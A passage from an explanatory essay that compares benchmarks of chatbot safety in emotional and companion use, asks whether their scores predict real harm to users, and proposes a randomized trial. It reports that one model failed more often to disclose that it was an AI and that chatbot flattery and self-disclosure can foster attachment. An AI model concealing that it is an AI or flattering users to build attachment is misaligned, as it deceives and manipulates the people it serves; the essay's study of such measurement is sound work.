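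K-Bench's patient instructions, scoring examples and transcripts are private, which protects the test but makes it harder for outsiders to find errors in it. By contrast, anyone can inspect EMPATH's scenarios and criteria. A sensible compromise would be to publish old cases regularly and replace them with new private ones.

### From scores to harm

None of these tests has shown that people who use a better-scoring model fare better. *EUDAIMONIA* describes what it measures as precursors of harm, not harm itself. It supports the link to harm with psychological research, such as studies showing that flattery and self-disclosure make people like each other more, and with court cases about young users. The research makes it plausible that these behaviours increase attachment, but the month-long trial of warm and cold chatbots suggests that attachment isn't always harmful.

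GPT-5.5 ranks first overall in K-Bench but fails more than a quarter of the checks in *EUDAIMONIA*. The results are compatible because K-Bench mainly measures clinical conversation, while *EUDAIMONIA* measures boundaries. But the two tests can't both be measures of a single quality called safety, and nobody knows which better predicts how a user will be doing in a year.

The scores are more useful for comparing successive versions of the same model. Claude Opus 5.5 failed slightly fewer checks overall than Claude Opus 4.7, but its failure rate on disclosing that it was an AI rose by 16 points. A developer who sees such a change before release can investigate it without knowing exactly how much harm it would do.

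A company could test whether a score predicts harm by training two versions of a model that differ mainly in how often they break the Social AI Design Code. It could randomly assign volunteers to one version for several months, while independent researchers record their loneliness, time with friends and ability to cut down on chatbot use. If the two groups fared the same, the code might still be worth following for the sake of honesty, but a low failure rate would not be evidence that a chatbot is good for its users.
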